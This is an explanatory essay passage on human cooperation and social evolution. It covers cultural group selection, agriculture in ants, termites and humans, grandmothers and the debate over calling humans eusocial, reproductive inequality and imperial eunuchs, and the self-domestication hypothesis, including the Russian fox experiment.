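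Suppose 100 people have 10 units of grain each. They can pool grain to feed workers on an irrigation canal. The canal returns three times the grain they put in, and everyone gets an equal share. Someone who contributes 10 units alone gets back only 0.3, so nobody contributes and everyone ends up with 10.

Now suppose they agree that each person will pay 10 units, 9 for the canal and 1 for guards, who will collect a fine of 10 units from anyone who doesn't pay. If everyone pays, each receives 27. A person who refuses pays the fine and receives 26.7 from the other 99 people's payments. Paying is slightly better than refusing, and everyone is far better off than before.

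The village can adopt this rule without any other village dying out, because its members can see that it would benefit them. Competition between groups may still help the rule spread, but it no longer has to offset a loss to those who follow it. Institutions can also change within a lifetime, which the New Guinea extinction rates could not explain.

The main difficulty is reaching and keeping a good agreement. In the example everyone gains equally, but a powerful family might bargain for a larger share of the water, or the guards might take bribes. A group can also keep a bad rule if those who benefit from it can block changes. Competition with other groups gives people a reason to reform such rules, so the two explanations are compatible.

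If Powers and colleagues are right, large-scale cooperation is weak evidence for a transition in individuality. The villagers maintain the canal because each of them gets more grain. They keep their separate interests and would stop contributing if the arrangement no longer benefited them.

### Repeated dealings and competition between groups

Computer simulations suggest that repeated interaction is a weaker explanation for human cooperation than it looks. Many biologists have argued that ancestral people benefited from being generous and returning favours because they mostly dealt with the same few partners. On this view, people are still kind to strangers they will never meet again because they instinctively treat every meeting as the start of a long relationship.

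The simulations used a game for two. In each round both players receive an endowment, and the first can send any part of it to the second, who gets double the amount. The second can then send something back, which also doubles. Both do best if they send everything, but each saves by sending less. A strategy consists of an opening offer and a rule for responding to whatever the partner last sent:

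- Escalating players send back more than they received, so two of them soon give everything.
- De-escalating players send back less, so two of them end up giving nothing.
- Ambiguous players answer low offers with higher ones and high offers with lower ones. They might answer 0.2 with 0.4, but 0.8 with 0.6.

The simulated populations had 40 groups of 24 people, and either 8 or 16 members of each group moved every generation. With repeated dealings alone, escalating players often took over at first. Once everyone gave nearly everything, a player's exact response to a low offer no longer mattered, so these responses drifted by chance. This left some populations vulnerable to ambiguous players, who spread and then lost out to de-escalating ones. Cooperation collapsed this way whether partners met 100 times or 1,000. It lasted only when the modellers excluded ambiguous strategies.

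Competition between groups alone did little better. It supported cooperation only when few people migrated, the richer group was very likely to win, and the gains from cooperation stayed in the group until the contest. If people migrated before the contest, they took their health, strength and skills with them, sometimes to a rival group. Cooperation also gave groups no advantage over their own daughter groups, which were equally cooperative.

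Repeated interactions and group competition together often produced high levels of cooperation, even when each had failed separately. Repetition made generous reciprocity possible, and competition removed groups in which reciprocity had begun to break down. Small differences between groups were enough, since only 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in strategies was between groups. That share is close to the share of cultural variation between neighbouring countries and well above the share of genetic variation, although groups of 24 are not directly comparable with nations.

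People from two groups in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea, the Ngenika and the Perepka, played a single round of the same game. First players made larger offers to members of their own group than to outsiders. Second players tended to escalate with their own group and de-escalate with the other. Only the simulations with both repetition and group competition regularly produced this combination.

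The match supports the joint explanation but comes from one pair of neighbouring peoples. It also does not show whether the players inherited these tendencies genetically or learned them growing up, since the simulations fit either. Either way, the cooperation is conditional, because players in the successful simulations were generous to partners who were generous in return, whereas a sterile worker ant helps its colony without tracking what it gets back.

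### Waring and Wood on culture overtaking genes

In 2021, Waring and Wood built on the advantages of cultural selection to propose a broader theory, that humans are going through a transition in inheritance, from genes to culture, and that this is causing a transition in individuality, from the person to the cultural group. They argue that culture adapts faster than genes, so it increasingly solves problems before genetic selection can. Glasses, for example, reduce the disadvantage of poor eyesight, and caesarean sections save mothers and babies who would otherwise have died in childbirth. Since no individual could invent or maintain modern medicine alone, people's survival comes to depend more on their society and less on their own genes.

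*Cultural inheritance is driving a transition in human evolution* (2025) develops the theory and treats the transition as ongoing and measurable. The natural test is to measure how much of the difference in people's survival and reproduction comes from inherited culture and how much from genes. If the theory is right, culture's share should rise over the generations, and more of that share should depend on the group a person belongs to.

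Nobody has yet made that measurement over a long enough period. Archaeological and historical records show that culture changes much faster than genes, but a fast-changing custom may have little effect on how many people survive. Most cultural FST values describe only the present, and FST is only one side of the condition for selection between groups. *G* and *L* are still unknown for nearly all real customs, because measuring them would mean following many groups and recording how each custom affected its followers and their society.

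The step from inheritance to individuality is also uncertain. Waring and Wood's argument requires culture to belong mainly to particular societies, and societies to become the units that selection acts on, although societies often grow and seldom produce daughter societies. But useful culture can spread to everyone. If every country adopted the same vaccines and farming methods, people would depend on culture more than ever while the differences between their societies shrank.

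## Agriculture in ants, termites and humans compared

Farming may have changed human societies more than any other practice. The economists Gowdy and Krall (2015) argue in *The economic origins of ultrasociality* that it changed them in the same way as it changed the few ants and termites that grow their own food. They define ultrasociality as the social organization of species with a complex division of labour, city-states and an almost exclusive dependence on agriculture. This definition, like Gowdy's later one, excludes hunter-gatherers.

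### From growing food to an economic unit

The argument starts with control over the food supply. Foragers who work twice as hard may run out of game nearby, so extra effort soon brings little extra food. Farmers can turn extra work into a bigger harvest by clearing more land, saving more seed and bringing in water.

Farm work also divides easily into tasks such as planting, weeding, storing and guarding, and workers who keep to one task can get better at it. A larger group can divide the work more finely and take on bigger projects. If a canal takes 2,000 person-days to dig, each person in a village of 50 has to dig for 40 days, but each person in a village of 500 has to dig for only four.

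The surplus feeds more children and some people who produce no food. The group grows, needs more land and competes with its neighbours. Gowdy and Krall think this competition favoured the groups that organized production best, which then grew further.

Agriculture makes individuals less autonomous. A full-time potter depends on farmers for food, and a farmer can't abandon a field two months before harvest. The group becomes the unit that makes a living. Gowdy and Krall think humans may have begun the same transition as ants, though they don't suggest that humans have become like ants in a colony.

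Similar farming civilizations arose independently. When Spanish soldiers reached central Mexico in 1519, they found cities, kings, priests, markets and irrigation works, although the peoples of the two hemispheres had been apart for some 15,000 years. Gowdy and Krall attribute such similarities to selection among groups. In *Ultrasociality without group selection*, the psychologist Krasnow (2016) offers the simpler explanation that people everywhere have much the same psychology, so they develop similar customs in similar conditions.

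### How ants and termites farm

Leafcutter ants live in the Americas and grow a fungus on fresh leaves. Larger workers cut the leaves and carry the pieces home. Smaller workers chew the pieces to a pulp, add droplets of their faeces as manure and plant tufts of fungus on top. The smallest workers weed out moulds. Many leafcutters also carry bacteria on their bodies that make antibiotics against a parasite of the crop. The fungus grows swollen, nutritious tips, which the ants eat and feed to their larvae. A young queen takes a pellet of fungus with her on her mating flight and uses it to start a new garden.

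A mature colony of the leafcutter genus *Atta* can have several million workers, and the largest soldiers weigh around 200 times as much as the smallest gardeners.

Fungus-growing termites live in Africa and Asia. Their workers eat dead wood, grass and fallen leaves, and build the barely digested remains into a spongy comb. Fungus grows on the comb and breaks down the tough plant matter, and the termites then eat the fungus and the older comb. The largest colonies have more than a million members, including a king, a queen who may lay thousands of eggs a day, and sterile workers and soldiers.

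Ants began farming about 66 million years ago, according to a 2024 estimate by Ted Schultz and colleagues, who compared genes from 276 ants and 475 fungi. Around that time, an asteroid impact blocked much of the sunlight, which killed plants and left fungi with plenty of dead matter to live on. About 27 million years ago, one group of the ants' fungi became unable to live without ants. Leafcutter ants now grow one of that group's descendants.

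| | Leafcutter ants | Fungus-growing termites | Farming humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food grown | Fungus on fresh leaves | Fungus on dead plant matter | Many crops and animals |
| Start of farming | About 66 million years ago, among their ancestors | About 30 million years ago | A little over 10,000 years ago |
| Largest societies | Several million | Over a million | Over a billion |
| Who breeds | Usually one queen, who has mated with several males | Usually one king and one queen | Most adults |
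| What decides a member's job | Mainly body size and age | Mainly caste, sex and age | Learning, custom, property and trade |
| How farming passes on | Instinct, and fungus that the new queen carries | Instinct, and in most species spores gathered afresh | Teaching and imitation |

Ants and people thus developed similar economies by very different means. Krasnow objects that the similarity is abstract, because people have to solve far harder mental problems than ants do to do well in a society. The anthropologist Hal Levine would rather compare humans with chimpanzees, since close relatives can show which traits are shared and which are new. Distant species can still show what makes large groups productive, much as birds and bats both show something about flight, but they are less useful for explaining how people came to live in such groups.

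### Insect castes without farms

Sterile castes are much older than farming. Ants had queens and workers some 100 million years ago, and termites also had castes long before any of them farmed. Only about 250 of the more than 14,000 known ant species grow fungus. African driver ants live by hunting, yet they form colonies of several million with specialized soldiers. Insects therefore don't need farming to have castes or very large colonies.

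Farming did not quickly produce large colonies in ants. Many relatives of the leafcutters still grow fungus on insect droppings and plant scraps. Their colonies often have a few hundred workers or fewer, with workers all about the same size. Ants farmed for nearly 40 million years before they had the type of crop that leafcutters depend on.

Henry Ferguson-Gow and colleagues compared species of fungus-growing ants in 2014 and found that those with larger colonies had workers of more varied sizes and queens that differed more from workers. This supports the link between large groups and specialization and fits Gowdy and Krall's argument, although a comparison of living species cannot show whether colony size or specialization increased first. Farming seems to have let some ants that already had sterile workers build much larger societies.

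The definition of ultrasociality makes agriculture look more important than it is. If a species must farm to count as ultrasocial, driver ants don't qualify, however large their colonies. Levine complained that the definition suits leafcutter ants and exaggerates the difference between foragers and farmers.

In *Disengaging from the ultrasocial economy*, their reply to the commentaries, Gowdy and Krall (2016) defend the definition and maintain that human ultrasociality began with agriculture. They accept that earlier societies had simpler forms of division of labour, but regard the complex form as both a cause and a defining feature of ultrasociality. That leaves the narrower claim that farming greatly extended a division of labour humans already had.

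### Human cooperation before farming

People could cooperate with non-relatives long before they began farming. Krasnow lists abilities that psychologists have found in both foraging and industrial societies, including judging what a trade is worth, building alliances and spotting people who benefit from joint work without contributing. If these abilities are universal, farming did not create them. Levine goes further and calls human ultrasociality a cause of complex societies, rooted in early foragers' need to find food together.

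Farming and complex societies also do not always occur together. Levine points to gardeners in the Amazon and New Guinea who grow crops but have few differences of rank. On the northwest coast of North America, people who lived mainly on salmon and other wild foods had permanent villages, nobles and slaves. Salmon can be dried and stored, so a lasting surplus of food may matter more for social complexity than farming does.

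Levine considers farming necessary for states but not sufficient. War, the local environment and elites' efforts to control more people and resources also mattered. Polities became vastly larger after farming began, but the first states in the Near East came thousands of years after the first farms, so other causes had time to contribute.

### Whether farmers gained

Gowdy and Krall rely on a form of group selection in which whole groups succeed or fail as units. The philosophers Kovaka, Santana and colleagues (2016) doubt that the theory needs group selection. They think that human societies lack key features of evolutionary individuals, and that people almost certainly took up farming because it benefited them personally. At Çatalhöyük, a very large early farming settlement in what is now Turkey, households worked their own small plots and stored everything except meat privately. Private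 property gives people a reason to tend a field for months, because they can expect to keep the harvest.

Farming probably did not make life easier for early farmers. Samuel Bowles estimated in 2011 how much food early farmers and foragers obtained per hour of work, and found no sign that the farmers obtained more.

Farmers' bones also suggest poorer health. Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues (2022) compared the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the heights predicted from their genes. Relative to earlier foragers, people of the Neolithic, the period of the first farms, were 3.8 centimetres shorter than expected. When the researchers allowed for differences in ancestry, the gap fell to 2.8 centimetres and could have been due to chance. Height in Europe is therefore only suggestive evidence of worse health.

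Farmers had more children than foragers. In many parts of the world, the share of young people among the skeletons in cemeteries rises sharply after farming arrives. The archaeologist Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel interprets this as a rise of about two births per woman. More deaths among the young could contribute to this, but the birth rate usually has more effect on the mix of ages in a cemetery.

Living people provide a more direct check. Among the Agta, a foraging people in the Philippines, disease and death rates are higher in settled camps, but women who settle and cultivate crops have enough additional births that they still leave more surviving children. The Agta are only a rough stand-in for the first farmers because they live in the modern world, but they show that a change can harm people's health while increasing their reproduction.

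A small difference of this kind compounds over generations. Suppose that forager women have five children each, of whom 42 per cent survive to adulthood, while farmers have seven, of whom 33 per cent survive. Foragers raise 2.1 adults per woman and farmers 2.3. After ten generations the forager population has grown by about 60 per cent, while the farming population is more than four times its original size, even though a farmer's child is more likely to die before adulthood.

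Krasnow, like Kovaka and colleagues, concludes that hardship among early farmers is not evidence of group selection. Natural selection acts on reproduction, not quality of life, so individuals can end up worse off without sacrificing anything for their group. Krasnow compares this to the appetite that leads people to eat Big Macs and have heart attacks.

Competition among groups may still have helped farming spread, since a large farming population could push foragers off good land. But the group's advantage came from its members having more children. Sterile workers serve their colony by giving up reproduction, so in this respect farming did not make people more like ants. Stearns argued that farming set back the human transition by lowering relatedness within groups.

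### Specialization and the self

Life in a large colony may make individual ants simpler. Among 18 species of fungus-growing ants, those with larger colonies had smaller brains for their body size. Gowdy and Krall expect that specialization also reduced human autonomy, as people came to depend on one another and fill narrower roles.

The psychologists Ainsworth, Baumeister and Vohs think that specialization made people more distinct (*Differentiation of individual selves facilitates group-level benefits of ultrasociality*, 2016). In their account, people first gain acceptance to a group by emphasizing what they have in common with it, then secure their place by doing something that other members do not. They reviewed research on groups and found that groups perform better when members remain identifiable as individuals, because people then slack less and are more willing to share what they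 know.

Ainsworth and colleagues accept that some autonomy is lost, since a group that can tell who did what can reward and punish people for it. But rewards work only on people who want something for themselves. A baker who works harder for more pay still has separate interests, and the bakery makes use of them. Human specialization therefore does not require people's interests to merge the way they largely do in an insect colony.

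Even leafcutter colonies have some conflict of interest. William Hughes and Jacobus Boomsma reported in 2008 that in about a fifth of the paternal lines they studied, daughters were unusually likely to become queens instead of workers. Such lines were rare within each colony, perhaps because other ants would suppress them if they became common. This competition persists after tens of millions of years of farming, although nearly all females still become workers.

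Krall restated the theory in 2023 in terms of an economic superorganism. The term conveys how hard it is to leave a modern economy, but it fits less well with people owning property, competing for jobs and raising their own children. People can also object to how the economy works and try to change it. In their reply, Gowdy and Krall ask how far an entire culture can change its own destiny.

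## Births, helpers and the proposal to call humans eusocial

Eusocial animals have overlapping generations, share the care of their young and divide reproduction, so that some members breed while others help. *Social terminology revisited* (Costa and Fitzgerald, 2005) credits Suzanne Batra with coining the word in 1966 while studying bees. Humans easily meet the first two criteria. Whether they meet the third depends mostly on whether women who have stopped having children count as non-breeding helpers.

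### Long lives and expensive children

Human generations overlap by decades, even without modern medicine. Among the Hadza, who forage in Tanzania, about 40 per cent of women live past 50, and these women regularly reach their 70s, according to *Lack of intergenerational reproductive conflict, rather than lack of inclusive fitness benefits*.

In cooperative breeding, individuals other than the parents help raise the young. The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy argues that human mothers evolved in groups where many people besides the father provided for children. One reason to believe this is how much food a child needs. *Living with own or husband's mother in the household is associated with lower number of children* cites a calculation that a child uses 10 to 13 million more calories than it produces by age 18. At 2,200 calories a day, that would feed an adult for 12 to 16 years. Human mothers also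 usually have another baby long before the last one can feed itself.

Kristen Hawkes and colleagues reported in 1997 that Hadza children normally gained more weight if their mothers spent more time foraging. When the mother had a newborn, the older children's weight depended instead on how much their grandmother foraged. Grandmothers have no infants of their own to carry and nurse, and CARTA, a research centre on human origins, notes that they often produce more food than women of childbearing age. But the Hadza finding concerns weight, and heavier children do not always live longer.

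### Grandmothers in Finland and Canada

In *Fitness benefits of prolonged post-reproductive lifespan in women*, Lahdenpera, Lummaa and Helle (2004) used church and population registers to count the grandchildren of 537 Finnish women born between 1702 and 1823 and about 2,300 Canadian women from the same era. In both countries, women had about two extra grandchildren for every ten years they lived past 50. Long-lived women had not borne more children themselves, so the result does not simply reflect healthy women having larger families.

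In the Finnish records, people whose mothers were still alive had their first child 2.4 years earlier and left shorter gaps between their first few births. A grandmother under 60 improved a grandchild's survival to adulthood by 12 per cent, and an older one by 3 per cent. Grandmothers made no difference to survival before the age of two, while the mother was still breastfeeding. This suggests that the grandmothers themselves helped, because babies should also have survived better if these families had simply been healthier or richer.

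Two extra grandchildren are about 18 per cent of the Finnish average of 11.3, but only 5 per cent of the Canadian average of 38.2. A woman is related by one half to her child and by one quarter to her grandchild, so two extra grandchildren carry as many copies of her genes as one extra child, which is a modest gain for ten years of life. Lahdenpera and colleagues accordingly think such help can explain why women live so long after menopause, but they note that other researchers doubt it can explain menopause itself.

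Later research on Finland found a narrower benefit. Chapman and Lummaa (2024), in *Grandmother effects over the Finnish demographic transition*, report that a grandmother's presence improved survival only for children aged two to five, and only if she was the mother's mother and lived nearby. In their sample of 27,204 children of that age born between 1761 and 1980, the benefit shrank as fewer children died. When a child's grandmother was alive to help, mothers still had shorter gaps between births after mortality had fallen, though the pattern changed. Chapman and Lummaa stress that these are associations, and that they could not account for a grandmother's health or whether she lived in the same house.

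The cross-cultural analysis that cites the calorie estimate found that women who lived with their mother or mother-in-law had fewer children. Poverty might explain this if it leads families both to share a house and to have fewer children. The generations may also compete for food and space.

Competition of this kind could have led to menopause. Johnstone and Cant (2010), in *The evolution of menopause in cetaceans and humans*, assume that ancestral women usually left home to join their partner's group. A young wife was unrelated to her mother-in-law's babies, so she lost nothing genetically if her own children took food from them. But her mother-in-law had a relatedness of one quarter to the wife's children, so she harmed her own grandchildren if she kept breeding. The older woman therefore had more reason to stop. Sear (2024) points out that this explanation is compatible with the benefits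 of helping. If it is right, menopause may partly result from competition in which younger women had the advantage.

### Women after menopause as a helper class

*A new eusocial vertebrate?* (Foster and Ratnieks, 2005) proposed calling humans eusocial because women spend much of their adult lives sterile and help close relatives. Szathmáry takes up the idea, calling grandmothers a "temporal nonreproductive caste" and humans weakly eusocial. He adds that grandmothers may have been crucial to teaching, since they pass on knowledge as well as helping to spread their genes.

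The ant specialist Edward O. Wilson, no relation of David Sloan Wilson, also applied the term to humans, using definitions that don't require a caste that never breeds. *The evolution of eusociality* (Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson, 2010) defines eusociality as some individuals reducing their own lifetime reproduction to raise the offspring of others, and credits it with the ecological dominance of social insects and humans. In *The Social Conquest of Earth* (2012), Wilson called humans eusocial because their groups contain several generations whose members make sacrifices as part of a division of labour.

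Tufts Now's *Social Insects, Your Grandma and Darwin* (2015) raises the obvious objection that a woman has to be a mother before she can be a grandmother. A sterile ant usually helps to raise her mother's offspring, while a grandmother mostly helps her own descendants. The grandmother therefore has reason to favour them over other children in the village, but ant workers in a colony with one queen have no separate families to favour.

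Counting grandmothers as a caste would also make some whales eusocial. McAuliffe and Whitehead (2005), in *Eusociality, menopause and information in matrilineal whales*, point out that female killer whales and short-finned pilot whales stop breeding at about 40 and often live among their relatives for decades afterwards. Older females do not seem to help others catch food, so they may contribute mainly through what they know.

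If menopause were the criterion for eusociality, few species would qualify. *Postreproductive lifespans are rare in mammals* compared 52 mammal species and found a significant stage of life after breeding only in humans and these two whales, although other researchers add belugas and narwhals. Far more species would qualify under the broader definitions. Some biologists would count every species in which individuals help raise young that are not their own, including meerkats and Florida scrub jays. "Eusocial" would then mean shared childcare, which nobody disputes in humans, and applying the term to a society would reveal little about how close it has come to a transition in individuality.

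### Why women did not divide into breeders and workers

In *The Insectan Apes*, Crespi (2013) lists ten ways in which humans resemble social insects. They include dividing labour, sharing food, killing some of the young in hard times, colonizing new areas in groups and making decisions collectively. Crespi compares women aged about 20 to 35 with queens, since they bear most of the children while relatives help to feed them.

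Crespi attributes many of these similarities to the help parents get in raising their young. An animal that raises offspring alone usually has to choose between having many and feeding each one well. Helpers reduce this trade-off, which may be why human mothers have babies closer together than other great apes do.

But Crespi does not consider humans eusocial, because women do not divide into queens and lifelong helpers. This is probably because large-brained babies take so much energy to produce that one woman could not bear several women's share of children, however much help she had.

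Mothers in the Finnish sample raised an average of 3.8 children to the age of 15. To make up genetically for having no children of her own, a sterile daughter would have to help her parents raise at least 3.8 more full siblings, doubling their family. If she helped a sister instead, she would have to add 7.6 nieces and nephews, because she is half as closely related to them as to full siblings. Unlike a termite queen, a woman cannot use extra helpers to rear thousands more offspring.

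Timing makes lifelong helping even harder. Downing, Cornwallis and Griffin (2017) argue in *How to make a sterile helper* that sterile helpers need completely overlapping generations as well as monogamous parents. On average, the Finnish mothers had their first child at 25 and their last at 39, when the eldest was about 14. A mother had therefore almost finished having babies by the time a daughter was grown.

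Helping also often shortens insect workers' lives, and Crespi thinks this can favour even greater differences between them and their queen. Children and grandmothers who help at home face little extra risk. Crespi does suggest that a temporary division of reproduction might have arisen among humans during food shortages, if dominant women had children while others stopped ovulating or miscarried until conditions improved. Nobody has yet tested this properly among foragers.

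### How evenly people share births

Researchers can measure how unequally a species' members reproduce instead of asking whether the species is eusocial. Ross, Hooper and colleagues did this in *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals* (2023), using records of 80,223 people in 90 societies and comparable data on 49 other mammal species.

Some inequality in births arises by chance. If 20 births fall at random among ten equally fertile women, a few will probably have four or more children and others none. Ross and colleagues use a measure called *M* that corrects for this. It is 0 when births are as unequal as chance would make them, positive when they are more concentrated and negative when they are more even. It also allows for differences in age, since a woman of 25 may have most of her children still to come.

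| | Inequality among males | Inequality among females |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | Below the mammal average | About average |
| Polygynous mammals | Varies, often high | Low |
| Monogamous mammals | High | High |

Monogamous mammals have high reproductive inequality even though each male has only one mate. Many of these species are cooperative breeders in which a dominant pair controls the food or territory. Raising young can take so much effort that other pairs fail without helpers, so most of the group's offspring belong to the dominant pair.

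Humans share childcare, but births are not concentrated in a few women. A young woman who helps with her siblings can usually expect children of her own, and others will help her in turn. Humans are therefore less like an ant colony in how births are distributed than many other cooperatively breeding mammals are, although humans cooperate in far larger groups.

It is less clear why men's family sizes differ so little. One possible explanation is rules against having several wives. However, Ross and colleagues found no significant difference in men's reproductive inequality between societies that impose monogamy and those that allow polygyny, and even where men may marry several women, few usually do. Another is that children need so much from both parents that a man gains little by dividing his land or labour among several households. The evidence gives each explanation some support, but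 marriage rules seem to have limited reproductive competition less than their prominence in human societies might suggest.

The data come mostly from foragers, herders, farmers and rural communities, and often rely on people's own reports of who their children are. They contain little about royal courts, where births were much less evenly distributed.

### Emperors and eunuchs

According to the anthropologist Laura Betzig, humans came closest to a reproductive division of labour in early empires. *Eusociality in history* (Betzig, 2014) describes foraging societies in which most adults had children and a minority of men had them with two or three women. After farming began, kings in Mesopotamia, Egypt, India and China, and later emperors in Rome, collected thousands of women. Thousands of eunuchs guarded and supported the resulting children. Betzig compares the eunuchs to a sterile caste and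 also counts unmarried slaves and soldiers as helpers.

The resemblance to a hive is weaker outside the palace. If a Roman emperor had fathered 1,000 children, they would have made up about one in 50,000 of the empire's inhabitants, whereas a honeybee queen is the mother of nearly every bee in her hive. Many of the supposed helpers also had families. For about two centuries, the Roman army banned serving soldiers from marrying, but many had children anyway.

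Eunuchs were sterile, but they gained nothing genetically from serving the ruler. A worker bee raises her own brothers and sisters, while most eunuchs were unrelated to the ruler and many were slaves who had been castrated by force. An empire also had to keep finding new eunuchs, because the ruler could not produce them as offspring the way a queen bee produces workers.

Sterility also did not remove private ambition. Rulers valued eunuchs partly because they had no children to enrich, but in AD 135 the Chinese court allowed eunuchs to leave noble titles to adopted sons. One eunuch's adoptive grandson, Cao Cao, later controlled northern China. People can want to found a dynasty even when it will not carry their genes, so preventing reproduction unites interests less in humans than in ants.

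In her short Edge essay *People Are Animals*, Betzig argues that reproduction becomes unequal when people cannot easily leave. The first civilizations grew up in river valleys surrounded by deserts and mountains, so a farmer who resented the king had few places to go. Once people could move to new lands, rulers found it harder to keep many women and servants. This would explain why the trend toward unequal reproduction reversed in the last few hundred years.

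Ease of leaving is probably not the whole explanation. Monogamy is the rule in all nine market-based populations that Ross and colleagues studied, and in 11 of the 16 agricultural ones, so changes in law and custom probably contributed. Court eunuchs also depended on a state willing to supply and pay for them. The Chinese court still kept them long after Europeans had settled the Americas. The last emperor abdicated in 1912 and expelled most of the remaining eunuchs from his palace in 1923.

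## Fossils, genes and domesticated animals as evidence of human self-domestication

Humans may have evolved a temperament better suited to living in groups, although they never divided into breeders and sterile workers. According to the self-domestication hypothesis, people became less prone to violent outbursts because others in their group punished such behavior. Supporters compare humans with dogs and other domesticated animals, which are calmer than their wild relatives and often have shorter faces and smaller teeth. Unlike these animals, humans were not selectively bred by another species.

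### Reactive and planned aggression

The primatologist Wrangham (2019), in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, applies the self-domestication hypothesis only to reactive aggression, an impulsive response to a threat or provocation, such as punching someone for an insult. He distinguishes this from proactive aggression, a planned attack with a purpose, such as an ambush. The two depend on different brain mechanisms, so natural selection can reduce one without reducing the other.

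Fights within groups are 100 to 1,000 times less common among humans than among wild chimpanzees and bonobos. Yet nomadic hunter-gatherers have died in attacks by other groups at broadly the same rates as chimpanzees. Humans therefore seem unusually slow to lash out but quite capable of organized killing.

Comparing humans with living apes does not show whether humans became calmer, because human ancestors may have differed from both. Neanderthals are a better proxy for those ancestors. *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness* (Wrangham, 2021) cites a study in which about 5 per cent of both Neanderthals and early modern humans had skull injuries. This similarity does not suggest that fighting declined, but it could still have declined, because hunting accidents also cause injuries and the lighter skulls of modern humans may break more easily.

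### Friendliness or executions

The anthropologist Brian Hare calls his version of the hypothesis "survival of the friendliest". *Infanticide and Human Self Domestication* (Kimbrough, Myers and Robson, 2021) quotes his claim that late human evolution was "dominated by selection for intragroup prosociality over aggression". On this view, tolerant people did better because they could work with more partners and learn from them. Hare also suggests that larger brains gave people more self-control.

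Wrangham objects that a strong and violent man does not need anyone to like him. If nobody will hunt with him, he can take the meat that others bring home. If women prefer gentler men, he can force them to mate, as male chimpanzees and baboons often do. Friendliness could be an advantage only after something had stopped such men.

Wrangham's answer builds on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's execution hypothesis, in which weaker men joined together to kill bullies. Researchers have recorded such killings among mobile hunter-gatherers on every continent where they lived. Usually the group first tries ridicule, reprimands or ostracism. If these fail, its members agree that the man should die, and one of his own relatives often ambushes him. Without that agreement, the group might see the killer as the next danger.

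This explains how planned aggression could stay high, or even increase, while reactive aggression fell. A man who attacks rivals in anger makes himself a target, while the men who calmly arrange his death run little risk and no longer lose food or partners to him. *Honor in the Wild* adds that better self-control would have restrained outbursts while making people more capable of planned violence. Nobody knows how the evolution of one kind of aggression affected the other, so Wrangham claims only that planned aggression could remain high.

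Executions need not have been common to select against reactive aggression. If each copy of a gene variant for a hot temper reduced its carriers' number of children by 1 per cent on average, because companions killed a few carriers young, the variant would fall from 90 per cent of the gene copies in the population to 10 per cent in about 440 generations, or 11,000 years. Wrangham thinks this selection has lasted for at least 12,000 generations. However, temper depends on many genes and on upbringing, and a man killed at 40 might already have had most of his children. Nobody knows how often prehistoric groups executed people.

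Wrangham re-examined Boehm's 13 cases of chimpanzees ganging up on a male in their own group and found that the top-ranking male was an attacker six times and a victim only three times. The male who led the attack always held the top rank afterwards. This counts against Boehm's view that chimpanzees, like people, single out bullies for attack, which would predict that chimpanzees became tamer too. Most of the attacks seem to have been spontaneous, as chimpanzees cannot tell one another whom they want to kill or arrange to meet later. Their attacks settle which male dominates the group, while people can agree not to let any bully dominate them.

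The argument works only if humans had fairly sophisticated language before they became tamer. Other researchers think tolerance came first and made complex language possible. McCall (2025), in *Hominin Population Structure, Mating Systems, and Intrasexual Competition*, points out that Neanderthals had brains about as large as those of modern humans and made symbolic objects, so they may have had language too, but they kept their heavy faces. Some features of human skulls also seem to have lightened more quickly in the last 12,000 years, long after people could talk. Conspiracies do not obviously explain this acceleration, though they might explain how the trend began.

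### Shorter faces and smaller brows

Archaeologists recognize domesticated animals partly by their smaller bodies, shorter faces with smaller teeth, smaller differences between males and females, and smaller brains. Wrangham reports that *Homo sapiens* shows all of these changes, though brains shrank only in about the last 30,000 years and researchers dispute what the shrinkage means. The earliest known *H. sapiens* fossils, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 315,000 years old and already have short faces and reduced brow ridges. Wrangham therefore dates the start of self-domestication to shortly before 300,000 years ago.

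In *Craniofacial Feminization, Social Tolerance, and the Origins of Behavioral Modernity*, Cieri, Churchill and colleagues compared 13 skulls more than 80,000 years old with 41 from 10,000 to 38,000 years ago and 1,367 from the twentieth century. Brow ridges became smaller and upper faces shorter over time. The researchers linked this to a weaker effect of testosterone, although Duke Today's *Society Bloomed With Gentler Personalities and More Feminine Faces* (2014) notes that bones cannot show whether people had less of the hormone or responded to it less.

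They also linked the change to the spread of art and advanced tools about 50,000 years ago. But their sample has no skulls from between 80,000 and 38,000 years ago, so the faces could have changed well before or after the art and tools spread.

Faces can also change for reasons unrelated to temper. People who cook and grind their food need less powerful jaws and teeth, and a lighter skeleton may suit a less strenuous life. McCall emphasizes competition for mates. Where a few men have several wives each and others marry late, men have more reason to fight, and large, robust men may have more children. Among recent hunter-gatherers, population density was by far the strongest influence on these marriage patterns. Changes in population density could therefore have made faces less robust by reducing what men gained from fighting, even without executions.

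### The Russian fox experiment

Since 1959, researchers in Siberia have tested whether breeding animals only for tameness also changes their bodies. Dmitry Belyaev began with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from fur farms. In each generation, the researchers bred only the friendliest foxes, about 5 per cent of males and 20 per cent of females. Within eight to ten generations, the foxes whined and wagged their tails when people approached. Floppy ears and curled tails appeared soon after.

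This seemed to show that selection for tameness produces the domestication syndrome, a set of traits that includes floppy ears, white patches, short snouts and small brains. If so, short faces in human fossils could be a by-product of selection for a calmer temperament.

But the foxes were already farm animals when the experiment began. In *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019) traced their ancestry to eastern Canada. Farmers there and in Russia had bred foxes for more than 60 years before the experiment, and *Fear and Foxes* notes that the Canadian ancestors had attractive fur and could reproduce in captivity. Some of the changes people credited to Belyaev's selection may therefore have begun on the farms.

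In *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, Kistner, Zink and colleagues (2021) measured the skulls of 30 tame foxes from the experiment, 23 farm foxes not selected for tameness, and 20 wild foxes from Canada and Maine. The tame and unselected farm foxes had very similar skulls. Both differed from the wild foxes more than twice as much as they differed from each other. Relative to skull size, the wild foxes had about 7 per cent more space for the brain, and their snouts were about 2 per cent longer.

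Farm life may have changed the foxes' skulls through diet, confinement or earlier breeding, but selection for tameness then made the foxes much tamer with almost no further change to their skulls. Kistner and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot reliably infer a large increase in docility from skull shape. This seriously weakens the fossil argument, because human faces and temperament could also have changed independently.

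### Is there a domestication syndrome?

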